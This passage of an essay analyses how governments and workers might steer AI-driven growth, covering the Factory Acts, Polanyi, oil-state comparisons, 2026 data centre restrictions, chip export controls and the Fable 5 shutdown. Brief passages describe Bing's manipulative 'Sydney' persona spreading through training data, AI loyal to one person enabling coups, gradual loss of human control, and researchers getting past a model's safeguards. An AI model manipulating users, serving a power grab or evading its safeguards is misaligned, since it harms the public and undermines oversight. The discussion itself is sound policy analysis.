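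This freedom lasts only until the economy recovers. Officials still have to end the depression, and as they succeed, companies start investing again and regain their veto. Some reforms survive, mostly those that turn out to suit business.

In 2020, Block predicted that the pandemic would give a new Democratic administration an opportunity for reform similar to Roosevelt's, including a radical overhaul of taxes. Congress spent enormous sums, and in 2022 it passed large subsidies for clean energy. But the subsidies worked by making private investment more profitable, and the radical tax reform never came. The economy had recovered quickly, which under Block's theory would close the opportunity, but the Democrats' tiny Senate majority is enough to explain why the tax reform didn't happen.

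A crash in AI shares could leave the rest of the economy in much better shape than it was in 1933. Investors would have other places to put their money, and companies outside AI could still withhold investment. The government would mainly gain freedom to regulate the AI industry, which would have lost much of its value and could promise less growth. It could impose rules on data centres, but few companies would want to build any at that point.

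If AI companies began to fail, the first demand on the government would probably be for a rescue. In November 2025 an OpenAI executive's remarks suggested a possible federal "backstop" for the company's spending on infrastructure. Semafor's *AI stocks fall on valuation concerns* (2025) reports that a White House adviser rejected any bailout, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the company did not want government guarantees. Such refusals are easy while the companies can still raise money. If their failure threatened banks and pension funds, a government might feel it had to save the companies, as many governments saved banks in 2008.

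A rescue could make the government more dependent on the industry, because it would then own or guarantee assets that pay off only if AI keeps growing. But for a short time the companies would also need the government's money, and it could attach conditions. Officials would be in a much stronger position if they had worked out those conditions beforehand than if they had to devise them in a few days.

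## Workers' power over industrial capitalism, and what AI does to it

Governments have always depended on workers as well as investors, because they needed people to run the machines, pay taxes on their wages and fight in wars. This gave workers some power over owners and ministers. If that power is why governments came to regulate industry on ordinary people's behalf, AI that replaces workers could weaken this protection as well as take away their wages.

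### The Factory Acts

Britain's Factory Acts are the classic example of a government gaining partial control over industrial capitalism. In 1802 Parliament limited apprentices in textile mills to 12 hours' work a day but left enforcement to local magistrates, who mostly did nothing. An Act of 1819 banned children under nine from cotton mills and extended the 12-hour limit to everyone up to sixteen. Magistrates could inspect a mill only if two witnesses swore that the owner was breaking the law, and by 1825 there had been only two prosecutions.

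The 1833 Act was stricter. According to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, it limited children from nine to thirteen to eight hours of work a day, with two hours of school, and those up to eighteen to twelve hours of work. The Act also created four government inspectors to cover about 4,000 mills, and many owners ignored the law. If each inspector had visited a different mill every day, 300 days a year, they would have needed more than three years to see every mill once.

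Millworkers in Lancashire and Yorkshire formed Short Time Committees to campaign for a ten-hour day. Few of them could vote, even after the Reform Act of 1832, so they needed allies in Parliament. The best known was Lord Ashley, a Tory and an evangelical Christian. Some manufacturers also helped, including John Fielden, the senior partner in a large cotton firm, who vouched that shorter hours were workable. Other manufacturers wanted a law that would bind their competitors. In 1831 the MP John Cam Hobhouse told the Commons that large mills could not obey the rules and still compete with small ones that worked through the night.

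Most owners opposed the campaign and predicted lower profits and lost trade. In 1844 the Commons rejected a twelve-hour limit for women and young people by three votes and a ten-hour limit by seven, because five members voted against both. Three years later a new government had no agreed position, and the Ten Hours Act passed. It covered only women and people under 18, but reformers expected it to shorten men's hours too, since a mill could hardly run without the workers it covered.

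Owners responded with the relay system. They kept their mills open for up to fifteen hours and sent the protected workers in and out in split shifts. An inspector could tell from the lit windows that a mill was running, but not how long each person had worked. Marx complains in *Capital* (Bibliomania text) that magistrates acquitted the owners whom inspectors took to court. In 1850 a higher court ruled that the law was too loosely worded to forbid relays. Parliament then fixed the hours between which women and young people could work, but in exchange lengthened their week from 58 hours to 60.

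The ruin that opponents had predicted never came, which persuaded doubters more than any argument did. According to UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*, an Act of 1867 extended the rules to all factories with 50 or more workers.

The Factory Acts show that a government can change how an industry treats people without stopping its growth. This can be slow. Parliament took 31 years to appoint inspectors and another 20 to close the main loopholes. Workers had help winning the Acts, and did not win them by voting. But the ten-hour limit was effective because the mills could not run without the people it protected, whereas a similar law today would not slow a data centre.

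### Polanyi's double movement

The economic historian Karl Polanyi built a general theory on episodes like this one. *The Great Transformation* (1944) describes a "double movement" in nineteenth-century Europe. Governments and merchants extended markets to more of life, and the people this harmed pushed for protection. The conflict was sharpest over labour, land and money, which people buy and sell although nobody produces them for sale. Workers cannot store unsold labour the way a manufacturer stores unsold cloth, and they go hungry if nobody hires them.

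Polanyi thought the push for protection needed no common plan or ideology. Victorian Britain and Bismarck's Germany had very different politics, yet both introduced factory laws and social insurance. Landowners and bankers also wanted protection, and got grain tariffs and central banks. If Polanyi is right, AI-driven growth will provoke a countermovement once it harms enough people, and workers need not be the ones to start it.

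Polanyi also thought delay could be useful, because the speed of a change can matter as much as its direction. The Tudor and early Stuart kings could not stop landowners from enclosing common fields, but he thought they slowed enclosure enough for many displaced villagers to find other work.

The theory is better at explaining why people resist than at predicting whether they will succeed. Polanyi regarded fascism as one result of the same reaction against markets. Dorrell raises a similar worry about AI in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, noting that unemployment in Germany was just over 30 per cent in 1933, the year Hitler took power. Anger alone does not produce good policy. People who want protection also need some way to penalize a government that refuses it.

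### The vote as a concession

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rulers gave the vote to workers they had excluded from politics because they feared revolution. Rulers could try to calm unrest by promising poor relief or lower taxes, but workers had good reason to doubt these promises, since rulers could reverse them once the unrest had passed. The vote is harder to withdraw, and it lets the new voters decide on taxes themselves.

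Suppose a successful revolution would be worth 20 pounds a year to each worker. The rulers can afford to pay workers 50 pounds each in any one year, but will do so only when a revolt threatens, which happens about one year in ten. The rulers' promises are therefore worth an average of 5 pounds a year to each worker, less than a revolution. If workers could use the vote to bring in taxes worth 25 pounds a year to each of them, they would have no reason to revolt.

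The theory implies that workers can believe a promise of benefits even without the vote if the threat of revolution never goes away, because rulers then have to keep providing them. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany before the First World War, which had a strong socialist movement and an early welfare state but limited democracy.

Some direct evidence for the role of unrest comes from Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), who studied the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers broke threshing machines in 1830 and 1831. They found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. But fear of unrest cannot explain every extension of the franchise. Rivalry between the parties was a major reason for the Reform Act of 1867, and few people expected women to start a revolution if they were denied the vote.

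If police and armies run by AI made revolt hopeless, rulers would have less reason to grant new rights. Existing rights are safer, because in this theory the vote is valuable as a concession that outlasts the threat of revolt. The greater danger is a coup that takes the vote away. In later work, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites overthrow a democracy when they would lose more from redistribution than from a coup. Automation could make a coup more attractive, because owners would have more income to protect from taxes and would need fewer soldiers to seize power.

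### Strikes, taxes, armies and votes

Workers have had four main sources of leverage over industrial economies, and AI would not affect them all equally.

Strikes work because the employer loses money while nobody is working. If a port loses 10 million dollars on each day of a strike, its owners will pay a lot to end it. If automatic cranes can handle 80 per cent of the cargo, the daily loss falls to 2 million and the union can demand much less. Unions therefore do best if they bargain before employers automate. Dorrell describes two recent examples. American dockworkers demanded a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, and won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI in scripts.

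Taxes on wages give the government its own reason to care whether people have well-paid jobs. Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States and 46 per cent in Britain. If American wages fell by half, the government would lose about a third of its income. Mass unemployment would therefore give ministers a strong reason to act, which would weaken only once they had found another source of revenue, such as AI profits.

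Military service has helped people win rights. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, after millions had fought in the First World War, and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served. Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow. A commander whose weapons operated themselves would not depend on soldiers' obedience.

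Voting differs from workers' other three kinds of leverage because it does not depend on their economic usefulness. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and AI does not directly change that. Much of the disagreement about AI and political power is over whether votes would remain effective if workers lost the other three.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think that votes would lose much of their influence. They distinguish two ways people keep large systems working in their interest. People do this explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because economies, states and cultures have never been able to run without them. The researchers consider this implicit influence at least as important, but hard to notice because it has never been absent.

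Firms make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. If the money goes elsewhere, firms will produce for whoever has it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version of this. In the mild version, people can buy more than before, but their share of total income shrinks so much that firms have less reason to make what they want. In the severe version, AI systems and their owners outbid everyone else for land and energy, and even necessities become too expensive.

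Government officials can bend harsh rules, and there is a limit to how far police drawn from the population will go in attacking it. AI could replace both and help governments detect protests before they start. Elections might continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws too complex for voters to follow.

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Harmful ideologies have usually been limited because they eventually run out of followers to ruin. An idea that AI systems pass on to one another would not have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies now fall into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly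 because AI models reproduce it so easily.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, the state and public opinion can make matters worse, even if they might also let the state protect people from the economy and public opinion restrain the state. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising that help it replace more of them. Protective measures can shift the problem instead of solving it. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, people become less dependent on employers and more dependent on the government, just as the government becomes less dependent on them. This can happen without a plot, since each firm or ministry may have good reasons for its own decision to use AI.

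This argument is weakest where it assumes that institutions serve the people they need. American plantation owners needed enslaved workers and Russian landlords needed serfs, and both treated them terribly for generations. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to cooperate, which is why governments and owners so often banned unions. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people would lose leverage is therefore better supported than their claim that institutions generally tend to look after the people they rely on. Losing leverage would still be serious, because even brutal rulers had to keep their workers alive and worry about revolts, and AI could remove both constraints.

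### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about incentives. Drago and Laine think governments and companies invest in ordinary people because those people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools, because educated workers earn more. If AI does the work, schools no longer pay for themselves. Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", in which many countries rich in oil or minerals have poor and badly governed populations. They call states that live on such income "rentier states".

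They expect AI to be worse than oil in two ways. An oil field eventually runs dry, which gives its owners some reason to develop the rest of the economy, while AI would not run out in this way. Oil rulers also still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace.

Drago and Laine's own examples show how widely rentier states differ. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Drago and Laine take the comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain such differences by the threats that rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power during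 a rebellion and had to win people over.

This explanation supports only half of Drago and Laine's theory. Oman's ruler did not need his subjects' taxes, so their economic usefulness cannot account for his generosity, but fear of revolt can. If so, AI would endanger ordinary people more through its use in policing and war than through its effect on tax revenue.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, has saved over 300,000 dollars per inhabitant in a public fund, and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government. They quote the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press when it found oil. They conclude that few countries could copy Norway.

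That conclusion may be too gloomy for AI. Most oil states were poor or undemocratic when the money arrived, whereas many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI have been democracies for generations. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands also found oil or gas and stayed democratic. But none of these countries is a full test of the theory. Norway, for example, still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from other sources, and it could not run its hospitals or oil platforms without Norwegian workers.

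Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that such countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed individual countries over long periods, many from before they had oil, and found no general harm. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined the same data and found that oil did hinder democracy from about the late 1970s. By then many governments had taken over the oil industry from foreign companies, which had kept much of the profit. A study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies did not.

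These studies suggest that easily obtained revenue mainly helps governments that already face few checks. Who receives the money also matters. Oil revenue went straight to many rulers, while AI revenue goes first to private companies, which could become the state's rivals or its dependent allies.

By Drago and Laine's test, the intelligence curse will have begun when rich countries' governments depend on AI companies for revenue as Saudi Arabia's depends on oil. Oil provides about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's government revenue, while corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent in the average rich country in 2022, so by this measure the curse has hardly started.

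### Power without work

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can have political power without working. Every year but one since 2011, British governments have raised the state pension in line with prices, earnings or 2.5 per cent, whichever is highest. Pensioners cannot strike, and most pay less tax than they did when they worked. But they vote in large numbers, and politicians of all parties are afraid to upset them.

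Pensioners have political influence without having jobs, but it is less clear that a whole population could. Working people support pensions partly because they have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Many pensioners feel they earned the money through past contributions, and many own houses and shares. A generation that had never worked would still have votes, but fewer of these other advantages.

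Law is also slow to change. Courts enforce the rights of children and of people too ill to work, and governments have to follow procedures to take those rights away. Kulveit and colleagues do not deny this, but doubt that formal rights keep their meaning when nobody has an incentive to respect them. Neither side can prove its case from history, because no country has had an economy that did not need most of its people. History does suggest that rights have survived best where several groups could defend them. Courts, the press, local governments and opposition parties could do some of what unions once did, provided that AI did not weaken all of them at once.

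Another reply is that most people could lose power without humanity as a whole losing it. If AI systems do what their owners tell them, the power that workers lose goes to those owners. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could seize a country this way. A would-be dictator has always needed thousands of people to cooperate, but could replace them with AI loyal to one person.

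A concentration of power seems more likely than everyone losing control, at least at first, because it requires only that AI be capable and obedient. For everyone to lose control, competition would have to push the owners of AI companies and the heads of governments into handing over more and more decisions until they could no longer take them back. That could happen later, but these people would notice that they were losing power and could do something about it.

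The difference matters for political steering because a few people who controlled the AI could still steer growth, though citizens would have no say in where it went. The remedies differ too. Limits on who can command automated weapons would help prevent a coup, but would do little to stop firms and ministries from each delegating a bit more to AI every year.

### Jobs so far

The employment figures for 2026 show at most an early loss of leverage, mostly among young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more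 in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no fall in the total number of employees.

According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to other causes. Researchers in the other two countries did find a difference between more and less exposed jobs, which a weak economy alone would not easily explain. AI may have had more effect in some countries than in others.

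The pattern in France and the United States fits Drago and Laine's prediction that firms would stop hiring juniors well before they dismissed anyone. Workers can strike against dismissals, but unions will find it harder to resist a halt in junior hiring, because people who were never hired can't strike and those who still have jobs may not feel threatened. A workforce could shrink this way for years without the open conflict that produced the Factory Acts. For now, though, most people still work, and firms and treasuries depend on them.

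### What politicians and workers are doing about it

Politicians have paid little attention to AI's effect on work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the speeches about AI and work, and checked a sample by hand. They found 5,317, or about one in 285. The share has been rising, but was still well below 1 per cent in 2026.

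They then sorted the responses that speakers proposed:

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Workplace safeguards, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Retraining, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, basic income | 2.3% |

Most politicians want to speed AI up. Only the radical left mainly favours restriction, and Greens are evenly split. Social democrats, whose parties grew out of the labour movement, see AI as a threat about as often as an opportunity but still lean towards promoting it. The radical right sides with business-friendly conservatives, even though earlier research found that it is more likely to win votes from workers at risk from automation. Members of governing parties favour AI more than opposition members do, as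 we would expect if governments depend on investment.

The figures give little support to the idea that a Polanyian countermovement has reached parliaments. Much of the public resistance to AI has instead taken the form of local opposition to data centres. The near absence of compensation does not prove that politicians would abandon people who lost their jobs, since few people have lost them to AI so far and speeches are a poor guide to laws.

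Workers' political views are hard to interpret. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, and grouped workers by what they valued most in a job: pay, purpose, company or status. None of the four groups showed a statistically significant link between expecting AI to take one's job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party.

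People who expected AI to replace them were somewhat less worried about its effect on politics. Many of them thought AI would be good for jobs in their industry. Those who expected it to harm their industry were far more negative, and in Britain they were also more likely to consider the political system rigged. Jacobs stresses that these are correlations, so people who already distrust politics may be gloomier about AI. If the link is causal, anger may depend less on personal risk than on whether people see a shared loss. People can also organise more easily around shared losses, as the Short Time Committees did.

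Jacobs also asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to give up their jobs. About three quarters would leave for their current salary or less, while a fifth would refuse even 120 per cent of it. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many workers would accept a deal that took away their leverage. They can now defend their wages by threatening to stop work, but they would have to rely on votes, courts and whatever other pressure they could still put on the government to defend a guaranteed income it paid them.

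## Steering by restricting data centres, electricity and chips

Votes are the one source of leverage that AI does not directly take from workers, and in 2026 many Americans used theirs to oppose data centres. A company that wants to run more AI needs a site the town accepts, environmental permits from the state, electricity and chips. Public authorities can withhold each of these.

How much control a restriction gives depends on how easily a company can replace what is restricted. If one town refuses a data centre, the company can try thousands of others. If it cannot connect to the grid, it can sometimes generate power from gas on site. Advanced chips are much harder to replace because so few firms make them.

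### New York, Texas and Pennsylvania

Three state governments restricted large data centres within about five weeks in the summer of 2026. For scale, 50 megawatts is roughly what 40,000 American homes use.

| Measure | Projects covered | What officials withhold | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 14 July | Data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more | Discretionary state environmental permits, including pending ones | Local permits; sites mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | In force |
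| Texas grid pause, 3 August | Data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more | Approval to start drawing power from the grid | Sites that generate all their own power | No public sign of an end by 28 November |
| Texas permit pause, 21 September | Data centres that need state environmental permits | Those permits | Permits already issued | Ended by 16 November |
| Pennsylvania, 18 August | New applications for data centres above 25 megawatts | State environmental permits, until local authorities approve | Earlier applications | In force |

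Governor Kathy Hochul's order pausing data centre permits in New York sets no end date, although it is widely known as a one-year moratorium. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that the pause lasts until regulators finish studying how data centres affect the state's environment and power supply. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

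The higher threshold leaves out some projects, such as DataBank's proposed expansion of a data centre in Orangetown. The company's lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal (2026) that the whole site would stay under 50 megawatts. The governor's order did not cover the project, but the town's planning board then slowed it by voting unanimously for a deeper environmental review.

The pause has cost New York little so far because there was hardly any industry to stop, as Izaguirre (2026) reported in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*. Developers had asked to connect more than 12 gigawatts, over six times what OpenAI's entire computing capacity drew at the end of 2025, but a request costs far less than a data centre, so that figure may overstate what would have been built.

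Texas is a more serious test because developers badly want to build there. Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to check every data centre waiting for a grid connection (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Requests had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. Each project had to disclose its owners, subsidies, power and water sources, and plans for dealing with noise.

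Much of that queue was probably never going to be built. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September the grid operator, ERCOT, excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first group study. It conditionally placed another 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts, in the top tier. Even those projects would add demand equal to nearly three quarters of the state's record.

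The larger developers did not fight the audit. Within a week, the trade journalist Sonal Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that a growing group of operators had accepted Abbott's terms. They had good reason to, since an audit that removes speculators moves serious projects up the queue.

Building also continued. Epoch AI estimates that the last two of eight buildings on a campus in Abilene came online around 1 November, during both pauses, though Oracle has not confirmed this (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*). Kern observes that the projects going ahead have a customer and their own power. Chevron, for example, is building a plant to supply Microsoft without the grid. A grid pause favours such projects, so it may change where the electricity comes from more than how much AI the state hosts.

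Texas's pause on environmental permits for data centres was short and incomplete. Campaigners found that the state's environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits, and the agency then shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Normal reviews resumed after eight weeks, although ERCOT's findings were not due until 10 December. The first permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project.

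Pennsylvania's order sets conditions on data centre development more than it stops it. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026) says developers must pay the full cost of the power plants and lines they need, hire and train local workers, conserve water and consult residents early. The announcement begins by saying that the state will review applications only from developers who make a binding commitment to these conditions. According to the details further down, however, developers who refuse can still apply, but they wait longer for a review and lose a sales tax exemption.

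This resembles what Willke called steering through context, since the state sets terms for data centres without fixing their number. If the terms hold, they will change who pays for the growth more than how fast it happens. At the time of the order, public databases listed over 100 proposed projects in Pennsylvania, but only 15 had applied for a state environmental permit, and five had all the permits for a first phase.

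### Towns, polls and campaign money

Local voters went further than the governors. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026. Voters chose some form of restriction in all of them except one in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 44 restrictive measures approved.

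Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and three other towns banned all data centres. In Kansas, one community passed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

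About 77 per cent of the votes went against data centres. But *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counts only 265,967 votes, or about 6,000 a measure. The votes were mostly in small places, and towns where nobody minded a data centre had no reason to hold one. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures were introduced by citizens' initiatives, not elected officials.

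National polls show majority opposition to data centres. Noahpinion quotes surveys for Heatmap News in which support for a data centre nearby fell from 43 per cent in August 2025 to 21 per cent about a year later, while opposition rose from 42 to 71 per cent. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports a poll by The Economist and YouGov in which 61 per cent were opposed, and one by Annenberg in which majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were opposed.

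The Annenberg poll also found that people's views of AI had hardly changed while opposition to data centres rose sharply. In the YouGov poll, 62 per cent expected a local data centre to raise their electricity bills. If bills, water and noise are the main objections, a government could satisfy many voters by making companies pay for their own power and build somewhere remote, and AI would still grow about as fast as before. But some of the opposition is to AI itself. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good.

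Political spending did not protect the industry from this mood. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares two funding groups, both financed largely by people in technology. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules and is backed by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million.

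Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported, 41 won, compared with 10 of the 17 that Public First supported. Many of the 48 were in safe seats, so the comparison is not very informative. Leading the Future's clearest success was a New York primary in June, where it spent 8 million dollars against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Public First spent 15 million dollars supporting him, but he lost. The victory angered many people in the industry, and after protests from OpenAI's employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned donation of 25 million dollars.

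Elon Musk spent over 445 million dollars, far more than either group. According to the Straits Times' *US midterms*, 205 million of that went to the Texas Senate race, which his candidate lost. Texas voters also replaced Abbott with Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centres, even though Abbott had already imposed two pauses. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers". Slade and colleagues, who write for an advocacy outlet, count at least 47 new or returning members of Congress who campaigned for a federal moratorium, and six governors who favoured one in their states.

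Data centres were only one cause of these results. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran. A federal moratorium is still unlikely, since it would need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants more data centres.

The elections complicate Lindblom's picture of politicians who fear only the market's punishment, because politicians who support data centres now have reason to fear voters too. Globes reports that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned the AI industry before the vote that politicians everywhere would keep away from the next project if Husted lost and data centres got the blame.

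### How much construction the restrictions stopped

The number of cancelled projects is a poor measure of what this opposition achieved. In an August 2026 article carried by the Hindustan Times, The Economist argued that many of them would never have existed. Its main example is Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who announced plans in Utah for one of the world's largest data centres without convincingly explaining how he would pay for it or power it. Local politicians made him scale it back, and three of them still lost primary elections over it. A land company in Arizona reportedly cut a 3-gigawatt plan by four fifths after local protests.

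Analysts at the broker Bernstein try to correct for this by weighting each plan by its credibility. They take Google's and Amazon's plans at face value, discount CoreWeave's and Nebius's by about half, and ignore O'Leary's. The Economist also found that developers had delayed or cancelled roughly 10 per cent of the pipeline, a share that had not risen in a year of growing opposition. Developers were far more worried about shortages of chips and workers than about governments.

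A steady 10 per cent can still mean more cancellations, because the pipeline grew. The figure also predates Texas's permit pause and the November votes. Even so, a rough calculation suggests that the effect on AI could be small. If computing capacity doubles every nine months, a six-month delay leaves it 37 per cent lower than it would have been. If the delay affects only a tenth of all capacity, the total is less than 4 per cent lower, which is under a month's growth.

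It is harder to establish whether construction moved elsewhere. The Economist says that developers have so far moved west and could later turn to federal land or foreign countries, but it gives no figures. Noahpinion notes that a model runs equally well from Texas or New York. However, moving takes time, and sites with cheap power and good connections are limited. After the midterms, economists told CBS News they expected building to become slower and more expensive, not to stop.

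Companies have also begun to spend on local goodwill. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire services. Goldman Sachs expected AI investment in the United States to reach about $600 billion in 2026, so even if Meta spent the whole fund in one year, it would be less than 0.2 per cent of that. So far, opposition has only slightly changed who benefits from data centres.

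### Chips for China

The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions that stayed within the limits, and a year later the Commerce Department tightened the rules. In December 2025 President Trump relaxed them, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds.

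The United States has received 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 and China only about a tenth, according to the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier. The controls probably account for part of the gap, but these shares don't measure their effect. Chinese firms also invested less than American firms, and they can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones.

The controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites a US government institute that tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the leading models in May 2026. In July the institute judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American one released about six months earlier.

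For economic growth, the quantity of compute matters as well as the quality of the best model. If two countries have equally good and efficient models but one has seven times as many chips, that country can run seven times as much AI labour. Once AI does a large share of the work, export controls may therefore restrain China's growth from AI more than a comparison of models suggests.

American export controls on chips slow AI much less worldwide than in China. As long as chips are in short supply, those that Nvidia is barred from selling in China go to buyers elsewhere. The controls therefore mainly change where growth happens, and with it the balance of power between states, as American governments intended.

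Nvidia took a charge of 4.5 billion dollars in the spring of 2025, when the US government suddenly required licences to export a chip designed for the Chinese market. The export controls also gave Chinese firms a strong reason to design their own chips. If those firms succeed, the United States will lose this means of control.

Chips also matter because nobody can recall a published model. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right points in the chain.

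### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

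Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Two weeks later the department allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned for all users on 1 July, after nineteen days, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American organisations.

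The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that in the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

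Anthropic got the controls lifted by agreeing to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. This gave the government a say in later releases, which outlasted the shutdown. The episode interrupted sales and foreign employees' access to the new models, but there is no sign that it slowed AI development. Developers went on building chips, data centres and new models.

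It did reduce trust in the United States. National Law Review reports that at the G7 summit the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that if the United States could turn off AI from one day to the next, it would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. Chinese models that anyone can download cannot be turned off in this way. In mid-2026 they already processed about 61 per cent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. A government that often uses this power may push foreign customers towards developers it cannot control.

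### A voluntary framework

Ten days before that letter, President Trump had signed an order for a voluntary arrangement under which developers would give the government access to new models up to thirty days before release. De Mooy writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the White House intends to keep the resulting framework secret. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a limited group for two weeks.

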